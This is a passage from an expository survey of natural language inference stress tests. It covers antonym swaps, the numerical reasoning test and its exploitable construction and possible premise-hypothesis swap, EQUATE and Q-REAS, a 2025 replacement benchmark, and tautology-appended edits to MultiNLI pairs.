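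Whether a replacement produces a contradiction depends partly on the type of antonym. "Inside" and "outside" exclude each other, and so do "rich" and "poor" if they describe the same person at the same time. Relational antonyms, such as "employer" and "employee" or "ancestor" and "descendant", name the two sides of a relationship, so replacing one with the other usually changes whom the sentence is about. For example, an organisation that wants its employees to be safe may want the same for their employer. Fourteen of the hundred pairs have a similar problem because they replace a male word with a female one or the reverse. "The chain wielder was friends with the man" doesn't rule out a friendship with a woman.

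More than a third of the hundred pairs include a word with a negative prefix, such as "inability" or "nonpayment". A model that stores one vector per word can't work out the meaning of "nondevelopment" from its parts, as a person can, and may have no useful vector for a word this rare. The encoder by Chen and colleagues in the suite also builds word vectors from characters, which could reveal a prefix, but it did no better than most of the other models.

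The hundred pairs also come from only about eighty sentences, so the test provides less independent evidence than it would with a hundred different sentences. One sentence about product reliability appears four times, with "undependability", "undependableness", "unreliability" and "unreliableness" as the replacements.

### Scores on the antonym test

| Model | Antonym, matched | Antonym, mismatched |
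|---|---|---|
| Balazs and colleagues | 36.4% | 32.8% |
| Nie and Bansal | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| InferSent | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| CBOW baseline | 6.3% | 3.6% |

Five of the six models score far below the 33% expected from random guessing. The doubtful labels can't explain this, because giving a model credit for every one of them would raise its score by at most about 14 points, and most of these models would still be below chance.

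Depending on the model, between 66.7% and 99.8% of the errors are false entailments, meaning that the model wrongly answered "entailment". The remaining errors are "neutral" answers, which are sometimes defensible on pairs like the one about the chain wielder. "Entailment" is much harder to defend, since almost no word entails its antonym.

The scores are also much lower than the results on Breaking NLI would suggest. InferSent scored 65.6% there, so it must have found at least 60% of the contradictions, compared with 14.4% on the antonym test. The two versions of InferSent were trained on different data, SNLI for Breaking NLI and MultiNLI for the antonym test, and the test sentences differ too. But the choice of words probably matters a great deal, because Breaking NLI uses only words from SNLI's training set, while the antonym test has no such restriction.

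Naik and colleagues compared "easy" antonym pairs, which the models tended to get right, with "hard" ones. They found that 89.8% of the easy pairs had occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the hard ones. This agrees with the frequency analysis of ESIM on Breaking NLI. Still, more than half of the hard pairs had occurred in such contradictions, so training on a pair doesn't guarantee the right answer.

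One likely reason is that contradictions in the training data usually contain many differences besides the antonyms. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, give an SNLI example whose premise describes a man in a white T-shirt taking a picture in the street. The hypothesis is "A man is wearing a black t-shirt." The antonyms make the pair a contradiction, but the hypothesis also omits the picture, the street and two buses. A model can label this pair correctly without learning what happens when the only change is replacing a word with its antonym.

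### Antonyms against word overlap

Dasgupta and colleagues counted how often antonyms and shared words occur with each label in SNLI. Among pairs that contain antonyms, 61.2% are contradictions and 18.0% are entailments, so a model could learn to associate antonyms with "contradiction". But of the 1,000 pairs with the highest share of overlapping words, only 8.5% are contradictions, compared with a third of the whole corpus. Pairs in the antonym stress test contain antonyms but otherwise share nearly all their words. The false entailments suggest that this overlap influenced most of the six models more than the antonyms did. The comparison is only approximate, because the counts come from SNLI and the models were trained on MultiNLI.

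Dasgupta and colleagues give figures for how well antonyms predict contradictions in the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, but the figures conflict. Antonyms appear in 43.5% of the contradictions and 8.7% of the entailments in that group. Contradictions make up 24.8% of the group and entailments 39.5%, so a pair with antonyms should be about three times as likely to be a contradiction as an entailment. The paper instead gives such a pair a 28.9% probability of being a contradiction and a 34.3% probability of being an entailment. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so we can't use them to determine how much overlap weakens the antonym cue.

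InferSent's behaviour on a set of comparisons shows how strong the cue can be for a familiar pair of words. From the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", Dasgupta and colleagues built two hypotheses:

- "The woman is less cheerful than the man", which is a contradiction.
- "The man is less cheerful than the woman", which is an entailment.

InferSent labelled almost all pairs of both kinds "contradiction" and scored 50.35%. When the two sentences contained exactly the same words, in the same or a different order, it labelled almost all pairs "entailment" and scored 50.37%. It had learned to associate "more" and "less" with contradiction but barely used who was more cheerful than whom.

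The antonym stress test contains only contradictions, so a model's score is the share of pairs it labels "contradiction". If the comparison set had been built this way, InferSent would have scored close to 100% on "more" and "less" and would have seemed to understand them. Low scores on the antonym test are still informative, since a model that labels "inside the house" and "outside the house" an entailment is wrong. High scores are harder to interpret, because the model by Balazs and colleagues may have outscored the other five by knowing more antonyms or just by answering "contradiction" more readily when two sentences differ by one word.

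The same ambiguity affects later work with the test. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) left it out of the main experiments on further training because a model trained on a single-label set can learn to predict that label every time. Pretrained transformers do much better on the test. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports matched scores between 63.9% and 74.7%, but those scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from knowing antonyms.

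### Swapping two words

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues started from pairs in SNLI's training set. For their antonym experiment, they looked for contradictions with one member of a known antonym pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. One of them was:

- Premise: "A soccer game occurring at sunset."
- Hypothesis: "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise."

Swapping "sunset" and "sunrise" puts the soccer game at sunrise and the basketball game at sunset. The pair is still a contradiction because antonymy is symmetric, so the order of the two words doesn't matter.

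Hypernymy has a direction, so a swap can change the label. In another SNLI pair, the premise is "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" and the hypothesis is "A pair of siblings are on a bridge." This is an entailment, since every footbridge is a bridge. After the swap, the premise says "bridge" and the hypothesis says "footbridge." The correct label is now neutral, because the bridge might not be a footbridge. The swap doesn't change the label in every such pair, because other words may determine it. The team therefore labelled the swapped hypernym pairs by hand and discarded incoherent ones.

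Under SNLI's same-event convention, the soccer example would be a contradiction even without "sunset" and "sunrise", because one sentence describes soccer and the other basketball. To isolate the two words, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues ran each experiment in two conditions. The original-context condition keeps both sentences as they were. The copied-context condition picks one sentence at random and uses it as both premise and hypothesis, so that only the two words differ, much as in the antonym stress test. An example is "A soccer game occurring at sunset" paired with "A soccer game occurring at sunrise".

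They then looked for three factors that might affect the answers:

- **Insensitivity** is the tendency to give an edited pair the same label as the original. A model that still labels the footbridge pair "entailment" after the swap is insensitive to it.
- **Unseen pairs** are two words in an order that never occurs in the training data. SNLI has training pairs with "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, but none the other way round.
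- **Polarity** is the label that a word pair most often has in the training data. "Sunset" followed by "sunrise" mostly occurs in contradictions, so its polarity is contradiction. Unseen pairs have no polarity.

The experiment used three models trained on SNLI: ESIM, the decomposable attention model and a conditional encoder, which turns the premise into a vector and then uses that vector to process the hypothesis. The models scored 88.2%, 85.4% and 78.2% respectively on SNLI's development set. On the experiment's own samples, they scored as follows.

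| Word pairs and context | Examples scored | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, original context | Before the swap | 97.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% |
| | After the swap | 93.3% | 94.6% | 73.2% |
| | After, unseen order | 60.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Antonyms, copied context | Before the swap | 95.3% | 95.8% | 50.8% |
| | After the swap | 93.3% | 92.9% | 48.0% |
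| | After, unseen order | 57.5% | 50.0% | 17.5% |
| Hypernyms, original context | Before the swap | 89.8% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| | After the swap | 64.8% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| | After, label changes | 31.5% | 50.9% | 27.1% |
| Hypernyms, copied context | Before the swap | 77.1% | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| | After the swap | 57.6% | 78.8% | 53.4% |
| | After, label changes | 55.1% | 78.3% | 51.6% |

### When the label stays the same

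On antonyms in their original context, swapping the words lowers ESIM's score by less than four points and does not lower the decomposable attention model's. The models could get these scores without having learned that antonymy is symmetric. A model that ignored the swap would keep its original answer and be right, because all the pairs remain contradictions. A model that relied only on polarity would score 89%, because the new word order has a polarity other than contradiction, or none, in only 11% of the pairs.

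Antonym pairs that appeared in training only in the opposite order are a better test of symmetry. A person who knows that sunset and sunrise are different times of day doesn't need to see the words in both orders. ESIM gets 60.0% of the reversed pairs right, compared with about 95% of the rest.

Only 40 of the 620 swapped pairs have an unseen order, so ESIM's 60.0% is 24 correct answers, and its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Even the top of that range is far below 95%, but it's less clear that word order causes the gap. Frequent pairs such as "young" and "old" tend to occur in both orders, so the unseen orders probably belong to rarer pairs, and the models may do badly on those pairs because they are rare. A fairer comparison would match seen and unseen orders by how often the two words occur together.

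Nothing in the design of these models makes them treat antonyms symmetrically. The decomposable attention model builds one vector for the premise and one for the hypothesis, then passes both to a classifier in a fixed order. The classifier has to learn from examples that swapping the two vectors shouldn't affect whether there is a contradiction. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) tested the model on reversed contradictions from SNLI and proposed a variant that first decides between contradiction and non-contradiction, then between entailment and neutral. Separating the decisions had little effect on benchmark accuracy, with the two versions scoring 86.71% and 85.95% on the ordinary test set.

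Large language models also sometimes fail to treat contradiction as symmetric. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that about a tenth of their contradiction judgements on mathematical sentences changed when the two sentences were swapped. The paper also notes that the human annotators of SICK, an older inference corpus, were less consistent than this, so asymmetric judgements alone are weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of contradiction.

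Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, proposed swapping the premise and hypothesis in every pair of a test set. They argued that accuracy should hold steady for contradictions and neutral pairs and fall for entailments. Contradictions do keep their label when swapped, but a neutral pair can become an entailment, as the wine and champagne pair from Breaking NLI does. A model may therefore be right to change its answer on some neutral pairs.

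### When the label changes

The antonym swaps can't reveal insensitivity, since they never change the label. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore also edited the same pairs by replacing one of the antonyms with a synonym of the other, or with a more general or more specific term. For example, the premise "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down." Replacing "young" with "aged" makes the pair neutral, because the elderly woman may or may not be a mother. About half of these edits changed the gold label.

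ESIM scored about 72% overall, whether the edit was in the premise or in the hypothesis. On the pairs whose label changed, it scored only 55.4% in one of these two samples and 56.8% in the other. In the sample where it scored 55.4%, ESIM got 131 of these pairs wrong. It repeated its earlier prediction on 100 of them and changed to another wrong answer on the other 31. On the same pairs, the decomposable attention model scored 65.3% and the conditional encoder scored 47.6%.

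The hypernym swaps in their original context give a similar result, with larger losses for ESIM. About 42% of these swaps change the label, and ESIM gets 31.5% of those right. Its accuracy on the other 58% works out at about 89%, almost the same as before the swap, so nearly all of the fall in its overall score comes from pairs whose label changed. The same calculation for the decomposable attention model gives about 82% on the unchanged labels, very close to its score before the swap.

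These models had trained on the original pairs, which may make the effect stronger. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues compare the behaviour to nearest-neighbour prediction, in which a system finds the most similar training example and copies its label. The copied-context results support this comparison. Those pairs are less like anything in the training data, and around 93% of the swaps change the label, yet accuracy on changed labels rises from 31.5% to 55.1% for ESIM and from 50.9% to 78.3% for the decomposable attention model. However, ESIM does much better on the same copied-context sentences before the swap, and Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found that none of their three factors fully explains the drop.

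### Polarity and unseen hypernyms

The clearest evidence for polarity comes from antonym pairs before any swap. A few of these pairs usually had a label other than contradiction in training, although the examples in the experiment are contradictions. ESIM gets 90% of these unusual cases right in the original context but 40% in the copied context, where the antonyms are the only difference between the sentences. The decomposable attention model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. In the original context, other words can support the right answer. When only the antonyms differ, the models tend to output the word pair's usual training label. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sample contains only about twenty pairs.

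After the swap, the decomposable attention model scores 63.7% on antonyms in the original context where polarity and gold label disagree, compared with 94.6% overall. But 40 of those 69 pairs have unseen orders, which count as disagreements because they have no polarity. On the other 29, where the training data favours a different label, the model gets 24 right. Most of the apparent effect of misleading polarity in this sample therefore comes from unfamiliar word orders, so the antonyms are weaker evidence for that effect than they first appear.

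Unseen orders seem to matter less for hypernyms. In the original context, ESIM scores 69.4% on unseen orders and 64.8% on all swapped hypernym pairs. The other two models also do slightly better on unseen orders than overall. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that pretrained word vectors contain information about which of two words is more general, so a model can apply it to new pairs. This is plausible for ESIM and the decomposable attention model, but it can't explain the result for the conditional encoder, whose word vectors started from random values and were trained only on SNLI.

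The scores are consistent with a sample of only 36 unseen hypernym pairs, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the copied context, the decomposable attention model scores 66.6% on unseen orders and 78.8% overall. This gap may well be real, but it isn't statistically significant in a sample this small. Later work also found that language models have more difficulty learning the direction of a relation than its existence. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out that cosine similarity gives "dog" and "animal" the same value in either order, so it can't distinguish the two orders. In its experiments, the models represented the step from a word to a more general one better than the step to a more specific one.

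### Why the two designs give such different scores

ESIM scores 95.3% on antonyms in the copied context, while the best model in the stress-test suite scores 36.4% on pairs of almost the same form. ESIM's use of attention may explain some of the gap. The choice of antonyms probably explains more, because every pair in the swap experiment comes from a training contradiction that contained those two words in that order. On the antonym category of Breaking NLI, which has no such requirement, ESIM scores 70.4%. The 95.3% therefore measures how well ESIM classifies antonym pairs from its training data in a new sentence, while the stress test is closer to a measure of how well models handle antonyms in general, including some very obscure ones.

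The swap experiment is hard to extend to unfamiliar antonyms because it needs training pairs that already contain both words. The stress test can use any word that WordNet covers, but it has no matching pairs with a different gold label. These would be fairly simple to add. For each sentence in which "inside" becomes "outside", the program could make another in which "inside" becomes "within". A model that has learned the words' meanings should label the first "contradiction" and the second "entailment", while a model that relies on word overlap, or on the presence of any changed word, would give both the same label.

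## The numerical reasoning test and its flaws

The other competence test by Naik and colleagues is meant to measure whether a model can compare quantities. Its 7,596 pairs divide equally among the three labels, so always giving the same answer scores only 33%, which avoids the antonym test's main defect. However, a program generated the pairs by very regular rules, and anyone who knows how the labels depend on the position of "more than" and "less than" can label 82% of the pairs correctly without looking at a number. The premise and hypothesis may also be swapped in some copies of the test.

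### From word problems to sentence pairs

The premises come from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. Naik and colleagues didn't expect NLI models to solve algebra, so they used single sentences rather than whole problems. They dropped problems with long solutions or without a numerical answer, split the rest into sentences, and kept those that contained a number and named a person, place or organisation. This left about 2,500 sentences, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags."

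The program made one pair per label from each sentence:

- For an entailment, it changed one number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it, so that the new sentence was still true.
- For a contradiction, it did one of two things with equal probability. It either changed a number or kept the number and put one of the phrases in front of it.
- For a neutral pair, it took the entailed pair and swapped premise and hypothesis.

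Naik and colleagues use the cement sentence to illustrate entailment. Applying the other rules to it gives pairs like these:

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has less than 750 pounds |
| Contradiction, changed number | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has 450 pounds |
| Contradiction, added phrase | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has less than 350 pounds |
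| Neutral | Tim has less than 750 pounds | Tim has 350 pounds |

The last pair is neutral because someone with less than 750 pounds of cement could have 350 pounds, but could also have 200.

These labels are correct only if "350 pounds" means exactly 350 pounds. It could also mean at least 350 pounds, since a man with 450 pounds of cement does have 350. On that reading, the premise would neither entail "less than 750 pounds" nor contradict "450 pounds". Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* that people differ on such cases. Some think that travelling for two hours contradicts travelling for three, while others think that anyone who travelled for three hours also travelled for two. The exact reading is natural in a word problem, but it is a convention, like the assumption that both sentences describe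 the same event.

### Scores below chance

| Model | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM baseline | 31.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 30.3% |
| CBOW baseline | 30.3% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 30.2% |
| InferSent | 28.8% |
| Nie and Bansal | 21.2% |

The encoder by Nie and Bansal, the best of the six models on MultiNLI, came last. Random guessing would rarely score below about 32.3% on a test of this size, so even the BiLSTM baseline's score is unlikely to be due to bad luck.

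Naik and colleagues found that 78.3% of the errors shared by two of the models were false entailments. As in the antonym test, the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, and this overlap probably explains most of these errors. The models also seemed to take "more than" and "less than" as signs of contradiction, which fits what Dasgupta and colleagues found when they tested InferSent on sentences about who was more cheerful.

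Together, these two habits can push a score below chance. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 33%. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds one of the phrases, and "entailment" otherwise, scores about 17%. It gets every entailed pair wrong, because they all contain a phrase, and every neutral pair wrong, because it never answers "neutral". It is right only about the contradictions with an added phrase, which are roughly half of all contradictions. A model that reacts to the phrases only some of the time would score between 17% and 33%, as all six models did. The scores don't prove that the models worked this way, but a model could get them without being able to compare numbers.

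### Three rules that need no arithmetic

Liu and colleagues became suspicious of the test because ESIM had closed the gap on it after further training on only 100 of its pairs, far too few to learn arithmetic from. They found that three rules, applied in order, label most of the set:

| Rule | Pairs covered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 | 0 |
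| If the hypothesis contains one of the phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 | 132 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 | 1,231 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 | 1,363 |

The rules work because the program omitted the phrases only when it was writing a contradiction, and because every neutral pair is an entailed pair with its two sentences swapped. Neutral and entailed pairs can therefore be distinguished by which sentence contains the phrase.

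Most of the remaining errors are contradictions with an added phrase, which the last rule mislabels as entailments. A model could fix these by answering "contradiction" whenever both sentences contain the same numbers, because the program always changed the number in an entailed pair and never changed it in a contradiction with an added phrase. This would bring the score to about 98%, and the model would never have to determine which of two numbers is larger.

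Including hypotheses such as "Tim has more than 750 pounds", in which the number has changed and the statement is false, could have prevented this. Without them, the difference between "more than" and "less than" hardly affects the label. The four rules would work just as well if the same nonsense word replaced both phrases.

This doesn't invalidate the low scores from 2018, because the six models had trained on MultiNLI and had no opportunity to learn the pattern. But a high score from a model that has trained on pairs from this test is very weak evidence that the model can compare quantities.

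### Which sentence is the premise?

Under the construction rules, the hypothesis of every entailed pair should contain "more than" or "less than". Liu and colleagues instead found one of these phrases in the hypothesis of all 2,532 neutral pairs, while in 2,466 entailed pairs it appeared only in the premise. The premises and hypotheses appear to have been swapped throughout the file.

The 132 exceptions to their second rule support this explanation. They consist of 66 entailed pairs and 66 contradictory ones, all with one of the phrases in the hypothesis. Some of the original word-problem sentences must already have contained "more than" or "less than". If the columns were exchanged, each of these sentences would be the hypothesis of one entailed pair and one contradictory pair. Sixty-six such sentences would produce the 66 pairs of each kind that Liu and colleagues counted.

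An exchange would make the test useless for measuring what it is supposed to measure. The cement pairs show what would happen to a perfect reasoner who took the columns as given:

| Premise as given | Hypothesis as given | Right answer | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 750 pounds | 350 pounds | Neutral | Entailment |
| 350 pounds | Less than 750 pounds | Entailment | Neutral |
| 450 pounds | 350 pounds | Contradiction | Contradiction |

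The reasoner would get every contradiction right, since contradictions hold in both directions, and everything else wrong. It would score 2,532 out of 7,596, or 33.3%, the same as random guessing. Three rules about surface phrases would beat perfect reasoning by almost fifty points. The rules work equally well in either arrangement, as long as the second one looks for the phrase in the correct column.

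It is unclear whether the exchange was already in the file that Naik and colleagues released, happened when Liu and colleagues processed it, or appears only in their description of the counts. A copy of the 2018 release on Hugging Face doesn't show which, because the code published with it keeps the two sentence columns in the release's order.

A later version of the test appears to have the sentences in the right order. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combined the stress test with four other sets of pairs about quantities. A copy of that data on Hugging Face displays 25 complete pairs from the stress test. All seven entailed pairs have the added phrase in the second sentence and all five neutral pairs have it in the first, as the construction rules require. But someone may have corrected the order between 2018 and 2019, so the original file could still have had it wrong.

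Indirect evidence suggests that the 2018 scores came from pairs in the right order. In *EQUATE*, a rule-based system that works out relations between quantities explicitly scored 63.3% on the test, which would be very hard to do if two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Four other models have almost the same score in both papers. InferSent and the encoder by Chen and colleagues match exactly, and the two baselines differ by 0.1 points. Exchanging premise and hypothesis would probably have changed at least some of these scores by more than that. This inference fails if Ravichander and colleagues copied the 2018 scores instead of running the models again. They must have rerun or changed something, though, because the score for Nie and Bansal's encoder rose from 21.2% to 28.4%.

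The order of the columns in the 2018 release remains unresolved, which matters most for work that trained models on the released pairs. If the columns were swapped, the training would have taught models to confuse entailment with neutral, which could partly explain why ESIM got worse at MultiNLI after learning this test.

### Questions, fragments and ratios

Some of the displayed pairs also contain faulty sentences. Seven of the 25 have questions as premises. In one, the premise is a question about how many seconds Sandy takes to run 700 meters, the hypothesis is the same question about "more than 200 meters", and the gold label is entailment. A question isn't true or false, so it can't entail anything in the usual sense. Two other premises break off partway through, such as "1620 in 8 % stock, Michael earns Rs". That makes nine flawed premises out of 25. The sample is too small for a good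 estimate, but the problem is clearly not rare.

Other pairs are hard to interpret because they contain several numbers and the program changed only one. In one premise, a student obtained "more than 36, 65, 82, 67 and 85 marks" in five subjects, and it's unclear whether "more than" applies to the first mark or to all of them. Another describes toy bricks "in a ratio of less than 7 : 3 : 1", which has no obvious meaning. Mahendra and colleagues considered reusing the stress test for their own benchmark but rejected it, partly because of this ambiguity and partly because the neutral pairs are entailed pairs in reverse.

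The numbers are also easier to compare than they need to be. In all twenty displayed pairs with a changed number, only the first digit differs, as when 250 becomes 650 or 28 becomes 38. The cement example has the same form. If this holds for the rest of the test, no pair requires a model to compare numbers of different lengths, such as 99 and 101.

### Five sets of pairs about quantities

Numerical errors were rare in the MultiNLI sample that Naik and colleagues analysed, but numbers matter more in other kinds of text. Ravichander and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 29% of contradictions from Wikipedia and Google News came from mismatched numbers. They built EQUATE to test models on quantities in both real text and generated sentences.

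| Set | Pairs | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 2 | Older entailment competitions |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 2 | CNN articles and their summaries |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 3 | Headlines posted to Reddit's economics forum |
| Stress test | 7,500 | 3 | The 2018 numerical reasoning test |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 2 | Arithmetic word problems |

The first three sets use natural text, and many of their pairs require more than comparing two numbers. In one NewsNLI pair, the premise gives the ages of two suspects as 16 and 17, and the hypothesis mentions "two teen suspects". Identifying the entailment involves interpreting the numbers as ages, inferring that both people are teenagers and counting them. Crowd workers labelled the NewsNLI pairs, and their majority label matched the experts' label in 85% of a sample of 100. Experts then resolved the disagreements.

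AwpNLI requires a calculation. In one example on Hugging Face, Sam has nine dimes and his father gives him seven more. The premise entails that Sam now has 16 dimes and contradicts the claim that he has 17. The wrong totals are random numbers close to the right one, so a model can't reject them just for being implausible.

Ravichander and colleagues tested nine NLI models trained on MultiNLI, along with a classifier that received only the hypothesis. They compared each score with a majority baseline, the score from always answering with the test set's most common label. The last column below shows the average difference from that baseline across the five sets, in percentage points.

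| System | RTE-Quant | NewsNLI | RedditNLI | Stress test | AwpNLI | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 57.8% | 50.7% | 58.4% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Hypothesis only | 49.4% | 52.5% | 40.8% | 31.2% | 50.1% | −5.2 |
| Word alignment | 62.1% | 56.0% | 34.8% | 22.6% | 47.2% | −5.5 |
| CBOW | 47.0% | 61.8% | 42.4% | 30.2% | 50.7% | −3.6 |
| BiLSTM | 51.2% | 63.3% | 50.8% | 31.2% | 50.7% | −0.6 |
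| Chen and colleagues | 54.2% | 64.0% | 55.2% | 30.3% | 50.7% | +0.9 |
| InferSent | 66.3% | 65.3% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 50.7% | −1.9 |
| Nie and Bansal | 58.4% | 65.1% | 49.2% | 28.4% | 50.7% | +0.3 |
| ESIM | 54.8% | 62.0% | 45.6% | 21.8% | 50.1% | −3.2 |
| GPT | 68.1% | 72.2% | 52.4% | 36.4% | 50.0% | +5.8 |
| BERT | 57.2% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 36.9% | 42.2% | +1.7 |
| Q-REAS | 56.6% | 61.1% | 50.8% | 63.3% | 71.5% | +10.6 |

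The nine models score on average about 0.7 points below the majority baseline. GPT here is OpenAI's first model of that name, a pretrained transformer like BERT. GPT and BERT are the only neural models above chance on the stress test, and only by three or four points. ESIM's score of 21.8% also extends the 2018 results to a model with cross-sentence attention. Aligning words across the two sentences doesn't seem to help here, and may make a model more likely to ignore the one word or number that differs.

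On AwpNLI, five different sentence encoders all score 50.7%. They may have given the same answer to nearly every pair, regardless of the numbers.

The average warrants some caution because it gives the 166 pairs of RTE-Quant as much weight as the 7,500 pairs of the stress test. Much of InferSent's poor average comes from RedditNLI, where it scored 28.8 points below the baseline. No system reached the baseline on that set, but the comparison is harsh because the baseline uses the most common label in the test set, information that was not available to the models.

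### Calculating with quantities explicitly

Q-REAS, the last system in the table, uses no training examples. Ravichander and colleagues built it to show what explicit rules for handling quantities could achieve. It processes a pair in four steps:

1. It finds each quantity and records its value, its unit and some context, such as the associated verb. It stores values as ranges, so "fewer than 10 apples" becomes everything up to 10.
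2. It discards comparisons between incompatible quantities. For example, seven American soldiers in one sentence should not be compared with four Iraqi policemen in the other.
3. It looks for an equation that produces the hypothesis quantity from the premise quantities. If someone had three apples and gave one away, 3 − 1 = 2 justifies the hypothesis "I have two apples".
4. It answers "entailment" if it can justify every quantity in the hypothesis. Otherwise it answers "contradiction" or "neutral", depending on how the quantities failed to match.

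The number of possible equations grows very quickly with the number of quantities. Q-REAS therefore uses integer linear programming, which finds whole-number solutions that satisfy a set of constraints. The constraints exclude malformed equations and combinations of incompatible units.

On the two generated sets, Q-REAS beat the majority baseline by an average of 25.8 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT, the best neural model. Ravichander and colleagues report this 24.2-point difference as Q-REAS's advantage in numerical reasoning. On the three natural sets, Q-REAS beat the baseline by only 0.5 points and GPT by 8.6, which they attribute to Q-REAS's weak verbal reasoning. Q-REAS also suits the generated sets particularly well because it is designed to handle ranges and short equations, which those pairs require. Even so, its 63.3% on the stress test is almost 19 points below the three surface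 rules' score.

An experiment on NewsNLI gives a better comparison of the two systems. Ravichander and colleagues took entailed pairs in which a quantity appears in both sentences and turned them into contradictions by changing the quantity in the hypothesis. For example, a crash that killed 79 people became one that killed 80.

| System | Original pairs | Changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 72.0% | 51.2% |
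| Q-REAS | 75.4% | 98.1% |

No constant answer does well on both columns, so reading them together removes the problem with one-label tests. Q-REAS does well on both. GPT loses about 21 points when the number changes, and many of its errors on the changed pairs were "neutral" answers. The paper gives the size of the changed set as 218 pairs, but all four percentages fit a set of 211 and none fits 218. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

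Q-REAS fails when the language around the numbers matters. It cannot distinguish the people in "two people were injured" from those in "two people perpetrated the attack", because the number and the unit match. It also misses quantities with an implied unit, as in "killed four people and injured 80", and comparisons between different things, such as three birds and six nests. Its test for entailment wrongly accepts "Sam believed Joan had 5 apples" as entailing "Joan had 5 apples", because the first sentence justifies the quantity in the second even though Sam may be wrong.

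### A replacement test from 2025

Mahendra and colleagues wrote new pairs to replace the stress test. They produced neutral pairs by reversing entailed ones, as Naik and colleagues had, even though they had criticized that method. But they also added pairs that make the position of the phrase less informative. Some have a phrase in both sentences. For example, "Rasik walked less than 80 m towards north" is paired with the same sentence with 20 m, and the pair is neutral. Others put "not" before the phrase, so that walking "not more than 20 m" contradicts walking 40 m.

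They tested 49 language models on these pairs and on others that require arithmetic or a conversion between forms of a number, such as "16" and "sixteen". Always answering "contradiction" would score about 41% on the 9,120 pairs with "more than" and "less than". These are some of the results on those pairs:

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Pretrained transformer trained on NLI | 68.9% |
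| Flan-T5-XXL | General language model | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | General language model | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-instruct | Mathematical language model | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-instruct | General language model | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-rl | Mathematical language model | 38.1% |

Neutral pairs were the hardest. Most models identified fewer than 30% of them, and two of the mathematical models identified none. Skill at arithmetic did not reliably carry over to other tasks. DeepSeek-Math-7B-rl scored 56.7% on the arithmetic pairs, well above DeBERTa-v3's 45.1%, but did worse at comparing quantities than if it had always given the same answer. The large language models in the study had at most 12 billion parameters, and Mahendra and colleagues did not prompt them to reason step by step before answering, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or models that reason first.

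## Appended tautologies and misspelled words

For the other four tests in their suite, Naik and colleagues edited MultiNLI pairs in ways that shouldn't change the gold label. Three tests add an irrelevant phrase to one of the two sentences, and the fourth misspells one word. These tests avoid the worst problems of the antonym and numerical tests, because every edited pair can be compared with its original and the three labels stay about equally common. It is less clear what they measure, since the "word overlap" test lowers the overlap between the sentences, and the "negation" test doesn't make models wrongly answer "contradiction" more often.

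### Adding a statement that is always true

Unlike most additions to a premise or hypothesis, a tautology can't change the correct label, because it is true whatever the facts are. If *p* is the premise and *T* is a tautology, "*p* and *T*" is true in exactly the situations in which *p* is true. A hypothesis therefore has the same relation to "*p* and *T*" as it has to *p*, whether that is entailment, contradiction or neutral. The same reasoning applies if the tautology is added to the hypothesis.

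The old gold labels therefore still apply to the edited pairs. For a tautology *a* and a set *D* of pairs, Naik and colleagues define the model's accuracy as

Adv(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*f*(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i</sub>, *a*) = *c*<sub>i</sub>],

where *f* is the model's answer once *a* has joined one of the sentences, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the gold label, and 1[…] is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. They applied three edits of this kind to every pair in MultiNLI's development sets. One pair has the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history." Its versions look like this:

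| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As quoted above | The country's history has been turbulent. |
| Word overlap | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true. |
| Negation | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | The original premise, followed by "and true is true" five times | Unchanged |

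The premise entails the hypothesis in all four versions.

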